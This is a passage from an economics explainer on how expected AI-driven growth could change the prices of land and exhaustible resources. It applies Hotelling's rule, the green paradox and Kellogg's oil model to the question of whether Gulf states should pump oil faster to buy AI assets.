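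Suppose the land rent is 100 a year and grows as fast as output. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, the price is 100/0.01 = 10,000 at any growth rate. With θ at 2, it is 100/0.03 = 3,333 when growth is 2 per cent, and 100/0.21 = 476 when growth is 20 per cent. News that growth will rise from 2 to 20 per cent would therefore cut the price by 86 per cent, even though future land rents would be much higher. But the price would then grow by 20 per cent a year and, after about eleven years, pass the level it would have reached with 2 per cent growth, so owners would lose only if they sold before then.

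The calculation assumes that land rent keeps pace with output. Trammell and Korinek use a model with a fixed factor, an input whose supply cannot increase, which they call land for brevity:

Y = A · F(K, L)^α · W^(1−α)

Output Y is a Cobb–Douglas function of technology A, machines K, labour L and a fixed quantity of land W, with an exponent of 1 − α on land. In a competitive market, land therefore earns a constant share 1 − α of output, and land rent grows as fast as output. If AI can replace labour, steady growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by 1 − α. With a land share of 5 per cent, technical progress of 1 per cent a year then gives output growth of 20 per cent a year, compared with about 1.5 per cent without such AI.

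Land's share changes if people can replace land more or less easily than this model assumes. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily other inputs can replace land. In the standard model with a constant elasticity, when growth comes from more or better machines, land rent grows at the rate of output growth divided by this elasticity. If the elasticity is 2, land rent grows half as fast as output, and land's share shrinks towards zero. With interest at 41 per cent and output growth at 20 per cent, land that earns 100 is then worth 323 instead of 476.

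If the elasticity is below 1, scarce land eventually stops growth, and its share of income rises towards one. With an elasticity of 0.5 and an initial land share of 5 per cent, a tenfold increase in machines and labour multiplies output by 6.9 and land rent by 48, and raises land's share to 34 per cent. However many machines people add, output stays below 20 times its starting level and land rent below 400 times.

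Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, and this share is not rising noticeably. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, and rare-earth metals are widespread in low concentrations. These are good reasons to think resources will not stop growth at its present pace, but they are weaker if growth accelerates. At 20 per cent a year, output rises 20-fold in about 15 years, and energy use growing at that rate would reach the five-thousandfold limit in less than 50. A small share today does not rule out a limit either, since land starts with only 5 per cent of income in the example above.

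### Which land would gain

Owning a house is a poor way to bet on rising land prices. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of Montana pasture. Most of a house's value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people, which they expect to matter less in an automated economy. A house that earns 100 a year after upkeep is worth 3,333 if its rent grows at 2 per cent and the interest rate is 5 per cent, but 244 if its rent stops growing and the interest rate is 41 per cent.

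Open land could eventually become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world, and very rich people might bid up the price of the most beautiful beaches. Chow and colleagues also think that land and commodity prices could soar if AI can replace labour but not these inputs. They add that higher interest rates and any risk of extinction push today's prices down, so the overall effect is unclear.

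### Common mistakes

Treating land as an exhaustible resource greatly overestimates its future price. If the interest rate is 41 per cent and land rent grows at 20 per cent a year, Hotelling's rule implies that the price of land would rise sixtyfold in ten years. The price would instead rise about sevenfold, because the owner also collects rent every year.

For minerals, the usual mistake is to raise the interest rate without raising demand growth. With θ and the elasticity both at 1, raising economic growth from 2 to 20 per cent but leaving demand growth at 2 per cent makes the share extracted each year appear to jump from 1 to 19 per cent. The share stays at 1 per cent if demand also grows at 20 per cent.

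AI may also find substitutes for a mineral, which can reverse the result. In the last row of the two-year example, doubled demand next year raised this year's price to 80. If owners learn that AI has found a backstop technology that will cap next year's price at 50, this year's price falls to 50/1.5 = 33.33. Sales this year rise from 20 units to 66.67, even though demand next year is still twice as high.

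Expecting cheaper extraction has the opposite effect, because owners can profit by waiting. If extraction costs 20 per unit in both years, with the same doubled demand and no substitute, owners sell 16 units this year. If they expect AI to cut the cost to 10 next year, they sell only 12. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether AI is more likely to make a particular mineral cheaper to extract or easier to replace.

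## Deciding whether an oil state should sell oil to buy AI assets

Several writers want oil states to turn oil into AI assets while they still can. In *The Gulf States Aren't Diversifying Away From Oil*, Victoria, an economics student who writes the newsletter *Axis Brief*, argues that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have limited time to convert oil wealth into something more durable. Pueyo argues in *The Future of Petrostates After Oil* that Gulf rulers should extract as much oil as possible, as fast as possible, because he expects any oil left in the ground now to stay there. Bidisha Bhattacharya applies Hotelling's rule by name in ThePrint's *Is UAE abandoning economic logic by extracting more oil?* (2026). She thinks the rule no longer describes the oil industry, because owners can't count on higher prices later.

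The Gulf states have good reasons to sell oil and buy AI assets. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have enough oil to last about 70 years at their 2023 rate of extraction, and demand could collapse well before then. AI assets may earn high returns if AI speeds up growth. A government that depends on oil income also has far more to lose from a fall in demand than an investor who owns a few oil shares.

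But the argument conflates two decisions, how fast to extract oil and which assets to own. A state can buy AI assets without pumping faster, by borrowing, selling shares in its oil company or moving money it has already saved. Pumping faster also doesn't commit it to buying AI assets, since it could spend the proceeds on salaries.

### When everyone expects demand to fall

Take the two-year example again, with 100 units, free extraction and 10 per cent interest. Owners sold 52.38 units in the first year at a price of 47.62. Now suppose everyone learns that next year's demand will be only p = 40 − q:

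(100 − p₀) + (40 − 1.1p₀) = 100, so p₀ = 19.05

Owners sell 80.95 units this year and the other 19.05 next year at a price of 20.95. This illustrates the green paradox, the claim that owners who expect demand to fall later will extract faster now. Kellogg (2024), in *The End of Oil*, traces the mechanism to Sinclair (1992) and the name to Sinn (2008). The paradox worries climate economists because a promise to cut oil use later could raise emissions today.

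Owners lost 60 per cent of their wealth when the news arrived, and selling quickly doesn't recover it. A unit sold today for 19.05 grows to 20.95 in the bank by next year, the same amount it would fetch if sold then. The fall in demand that Bhattacharya expects is therefore compatible with Hotelling's rule, because the price drops at once and then rises from that lower level at the rate of interest.

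Selling early pays if the owner expects a larger fall than the market does. If next year's demand is p = 30 − q, the remaining 19.05 units sell at 10.95, and the early seller has almost twice as much as the owner who waited. If AI lifts demand to p = 60 − q, the price is 40.95 and the early seller has about half as much.

A state may also have a good reason to sell if it faces risks it cannot insure against. Kellogg cites an argument by Adelman (1986) that national oil companies should discount the future more heavily than private ones because oil is such a large part of national wealth. This seems a better reason to sell quickly than a forecast of falling demand, which every other oil owner can also make.

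### Why owners may drill less

Oil has to come out of wells, and a well drilled today will still be producing after demand has fallen. Kellogg's model of the world oil market builds on the Texas drilling study by Anderson, Kellogg and Salant, so companies choose how many wells to drill but not how fast each one flows. They keep drilling until:

cost of one more well = value of its future output − scarcity rent of the site

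Suppose a well's output is worth 100 and the scarcity rent, the value of saving the site for later, is 30. Companies drill until one more well costs 70. If an expected fall in demand cuts the rent to 10 and the value of the output to 90, they will pay up to 80 for a well and drill more, which is the green paradox. If it cuts the rent to 10 and the value of the output to 70, they will pay only up to 60 and drill less, which Kellogg calls disinvestment.

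The model has four groups of producers. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE form "core OPEC", which takes account of its own effect on the price and discounts the future at 3 per cent a year after inflation. The other three groups are the rest of OPEC and its allies, conventional producers elsewhere, and shale companies, all of which discount at 9 per cent. Output from shale wells falls by 30 per cent a year, and output from other wells by 8 per cent. At a constant price, production after the tenth year therefore provides about 18 per cent of the value of a conventional well outside core OPEC, but only about 1 per cent of the value of a shale well.

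In Kellogg's main scenario, demand shrinks to zero over 75 years. Total extraction falls from 1,624 billion barrels to 1,185 billion. If producers never saw the decline coming, they would extract 1,244 billion, so foresight lowers the total by 4.8 per cent. The result depends on the inputs:

| Assumption | Effect of foresight on total extraction |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | −4.8% |
| Demand disappears in 50 years | −8.5% |
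| All producers discount at 9% | −6.8% |
| All producers discount at 3% | +3.5% |
| Reserves of 1,283 billion barrels | +4.6% |
| No long-lived wells, all discount at 3% | +11.0% |

The revised version, *The End of Oil* (2026), which the *Review of Economic Studies* listed among its accepted papers in September, concludes that the green paradox and disinvestment effects are both modest and that disinvestment is usually the larger. The green paradox can raise total extraction substantially only if investments are short-lived and discount rates are below 4 per cent.

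The Gulf states are the exception. Core OPEC's scarcity rent starts at $30.88 a barrel, against less than $4 for the other groups, so it has much more to lose by waiting. Kellogg explains in a summary of the 2024 results that core OPEC produces more in the near term when it foresees a decline in oil demand. This supports Pueyo's case for selling oil sooner, but not as fast as he suggests, because each extra well costs more to drill than the last. The result also depends on an assumed discount rate of 3 per cent, which nobody can observe. If AI raises the return that Gulf governments can earn elsewhere, their initial scarcity rent will be smaller and they will have less reason to speed up production.

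Rising extraction costs also weaken the green paradox. Van der Ploeg (2018), in *Breakthrough Renewables and the Green Paradox*, points out that if oil gets more expensive to extract as reserves shrink, cheaper clean energy leaves more of it in the ground for good. The cut in total emissions can then outweigh the harm from faster extraction early on.

### What a large seller gives up

A Gulf state that pumps more also lowers the price of the oil it already sells. Kellogg's demand curve starts at 82.8 million barrels a day and $82.49 a barrel, with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5. If other producers don't react, an extra million barrels a day lowers the price by about $2. An extra barrel therefore brings the UAE, which sells 3.4 million barrels a day, about $76 after subtracting the loss on its other sales. It would bring the three core OPEC states about $52 if they acted together, because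 they sell 15.4 million barrels a day.

This gives a country that leaves OPEC a reason to pump more even if its view of the future has not changed, because it no longer has to consider its partners' losses. The UAE left on 1 May 2026. It had the wells to pump more, with a capacity of around 4.8 million barrels a day according to Axios' *UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production* (2026). It had already paid for that capacity, so leaving it idle was expensive.

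The Iran war makes the effect of the UAE's leaving OPEC hard to measure. After the Strait of Hormuz closed, UAE output fell by 44 per cent to 1.9 million barrels a day in March, according to The National's *Opec exit purely a policy move, UAE energy minister says* (2026). By September it was 3.9 million on OPEC's figures and 4.4 million on the International Energy Agency's. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the state oil company, ADNOC, disputes the data but offered no figures of its own. Richard Bronze of the consultancy Energy Aspects credits the recovery mainly to the UAE's willingness to take risks and restart exports before its neighbours.

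The war also gave the UAE an ordinary reason to sell now, because it pushed oil prices to their highest level in years, and a producer that can still ship oil does better to sell during a shortage than after it. But ADNOC is planning beyond the shortage. It aims for a capacity of 5 million barrels a day by 2027, and MEED's *Adnoc steps up crude expansion* (2026) reports that it may go further.

### A break-even test

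A state can check whether waiting is worthwhile with one formula:

rent needed later = rent today × (1 + r)^T / (1 − chance that the oil becomes worthless)

Here r is the yearly return on other assets of similar risk and T is the number of years. For oil that earns a rent of $50 a barrel today, the rent needed in ten years is:

| Return elsewhere | No chance of becoming worthless | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
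| 5% | $81.4 | $116.3 |
| 10% | $129.7 | $185.3 |
| 20% | $309.6 | $442.3 |

If extraction costs $20 a barrel throughout, the price must rise from $70 to $149.7 in ten years to match a 10 per cent annual return with no chance of a collapse. If AI halves the extraction cost by then, the price only has to reach $139.7. A large producer should use the extra income from selling one more barrel instead of the price.

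The test has to use a realistic average return on AI assets. If a government compares oil with what it hopes to earn on the best AI company, almost anything it owns will look worth selling. The AI and oil forecasts also have to be based on the same scenario. An AI boom that delivers 20 per cent returns would probably also raise demand for energy, so those returns shouldn't be compared with an oil forecast that leaves out the boom.

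The test also assumes that a barrel left in the ground today can be sold later. In Kellogg's main scenario, every group ends up with oil it never sells, so saving a barrel is worth nothing. A state should then extract any barrel whose extra income covers the full cost of extracting it. This is the strongest argument for pumping more, and it applies whether the state spends the money on AI or on anything else.

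### Paying for AI assets without pumping faster

Suppose a state wants to buy $10 billion of AI shares. It could extract another 200 million barrels of oil at a rent of $50 a barrel, or it could borrow. Kellogg reports a yield of 5.1 per cent on ten-year Saudi bonds in 2024. At that rate, the debt would grow to $10.51 billion after a year. If the state expects oil rent to rise by 10 per cent over the same year, it expects the barrels it kept to be worth $11 billion. Borrowing is then cheaper on average, but the state still owes the money if oil and AI shares both fall.

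Selling part of the oil company is safer, because the buyers take on some of the risk that demand will fall. But they will pay only what they think the oil is worth, so the state still bears the loss it already expects. Pueyo reports that Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, plans to raise $64 billion from privatisations over five years, and that Kuwait wants to sell a $7 billion stake in its pipelines.

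States with large savings can buy AI assets by selling other investments rather than oil. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has between $900 billion and $1 trillion by Victoria's and Pueyo's rough figures. Moving 5 per cent of it into AI would invest at least $45 billion, as much as the rent on 900 million barrels at $50 each.

A state gets no richer if it spends the rent, whichever route it takes. In 1977 the economist John Hartwick showed that a country can keep its consumption constant for ever by investing all its resource rent in capital such as machines and buildings. Hartwick's rule assumes that the rent follows Hotelling's rule and that capital can replace the resource well enough. It determines how much to invest, but not how fast to extract or which assets to buy. Norway comes close to following it by putting its oil income into a fund that invests abroad and spending about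 3 per cent of the fund each year. Kuwait's government gets over 90 per cent of its income from oil, so it could easily spend much of any extra rent on running the state.

### Shares, stakes or data centres

In June 2026, Philip Trammell and the economist Alex Imas discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel what countries outside the AI supply chain should buy. Imas said AI could be like electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the companies and people who used it, in which case a broad share index would capture the gains. Or it could be like social media, where the platforms kept the profits. If the eventual winners make up 5 per cent of an index and their shares rise tenfold while nothing else moves, the index gains only 45 per cent.

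Patel worried that ordinary indexes miss private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trammell thought the gap was manageable, because private companies account for well under 20 per cent of the value of American companies above a small size, and he expected the leading AI companies to go public soon. He favoured both buying an index and retraining workers, but gave priority to the index. A Gulf fund, unlike most savers, can also buy stakes in private AI companies directly, but it may choose the wrong ones or pay too much.

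Domestic data centres are a different kind of asset because their chips lose value quickly. A chip that costs 100 and loses 20 per cent of its value in a year must earn 30 after running costs to give its owner a 10 per cent return. If war or a power shortage leaves it idle for half the year, it earns 15, which is 5 less than the value it lost. Under Hartwick's rule, the state can count only 10 of the 30 earned in a good year as income, because the other 20 replaces lost capital.

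A chip could lose more or less than 20 per cent of its value a year. Trammell described Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing, as halving the value of computation every 18 months. At that rate, a chip loses 37 per cent of its value a year and must earn 47 per cent. But Patel noted that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, because better AI models had made computing more useful.

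Cheap energy is the Gulf's main advantage in this business. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) describes the build-out as a plan to convert cheap energy into compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. The region has done something similar with aluminium. Its five smelters made about 9 per cent of world output in 2024, a success that Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes to cheap fossil-fuel electricity rather than innovation. A data centre that depends on the same fuel diversifies a Gulf economy less than its place in the technology industry suggests.

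AI's demand for energy is also a reason to keep gas, and a weaker reason to keep oil. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year from gas plants running at 50 per cent efficiency needs gas with the energy content of about 28,000 barrels of oil a day, which is less than 1 per cent of the UAE's pre-war oil output. Data centres seldom run on oil, so AI would raise demand for oil mainly through faster economic growth.

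Foreign shares are therefore the better hedge for a state that already depends on Gulf energy and shipping, though Pueyo mentions that a foreign government might seize them.

### What Saudi Arabia and the UAE have done

Both countries are buying all three kinds of asset. In March 2024 the UAE created MGX, an investment company with a target size of $100 billion, to invest in data centres and chips. Saudi funds have a combined $240 billion to spend on AI, data centres and advanced manufacturing, according to *The Economist*, which Pueyo quotes for both figures. Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, which the Public Investment Fund owns, is building infrastructure and Arabic models, according to Digital Watch's *Gulf states reframe AI as the ‘new oil’ in post‑petroleum push*. Benaim writes in *Compute Is the New Oil* that a campus planned in Abu Dhabi could become the world's largest cluster of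 AI computing power. Most of these sums are targets and pledges, and Victoria warns that Gulf megaprojects tend to arrive late, cost more than planned and deliver less than promised.

The chips come from American companies, and the US government decides who may have them. President Trump agreed to sell advanced chips to both countries in May 2025. Before that, according to Victoria, the United States had required G42, Abu Dhabi's state-linked AI company, to give up its Chinese technology partnerships in return for access to American AI. Future administrations could add conditions or refuse licences, and a half-equipped data centre would have few other suppliers. *America holds the chips*, by an Emirati writer in the Washington Examiner, calls compute his country's most ambitious bet and "the one most likely to fail".

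War in the Gulf threatens both data centres and oil exports, so a Gulf state that depends on both could lose both incomes at once. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats disruption to either as a major threat to national security. Shares in a company in California or Taiwan, by contrast, would keep their value unless the war spread or hurt the wider economy.

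Officials do not justify any of this with Hotelling's rule. In its statement on leaving OPEC, published in Gulf Today's *UAE announces decision to exit OPEC* (2026), the UAE predicted "sustained growth in global energy demand", the opposite of the collapse that Pueyo and Bhattacharya fear. DW reported the energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, as saying that the world needs more energy and the UAE wanted to be free of constraints from any group. In the simplest version of the rule, an owner who expects more demand than the market does should hold oil back. In Kellogg's model, the same belief can justify drilling, because wells last for decades and earn more if demand holds up.

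Officials justify investing in AI as a way to diversify and gain influence. Soliman (2026) writes that Gulf governments hope to gain leverage by offering partners both cheap oil and large-scale computing, which requires them to stay in the oil business. The idea that oil states have limited time to convert oil into AI assets comes mainly from commentators.
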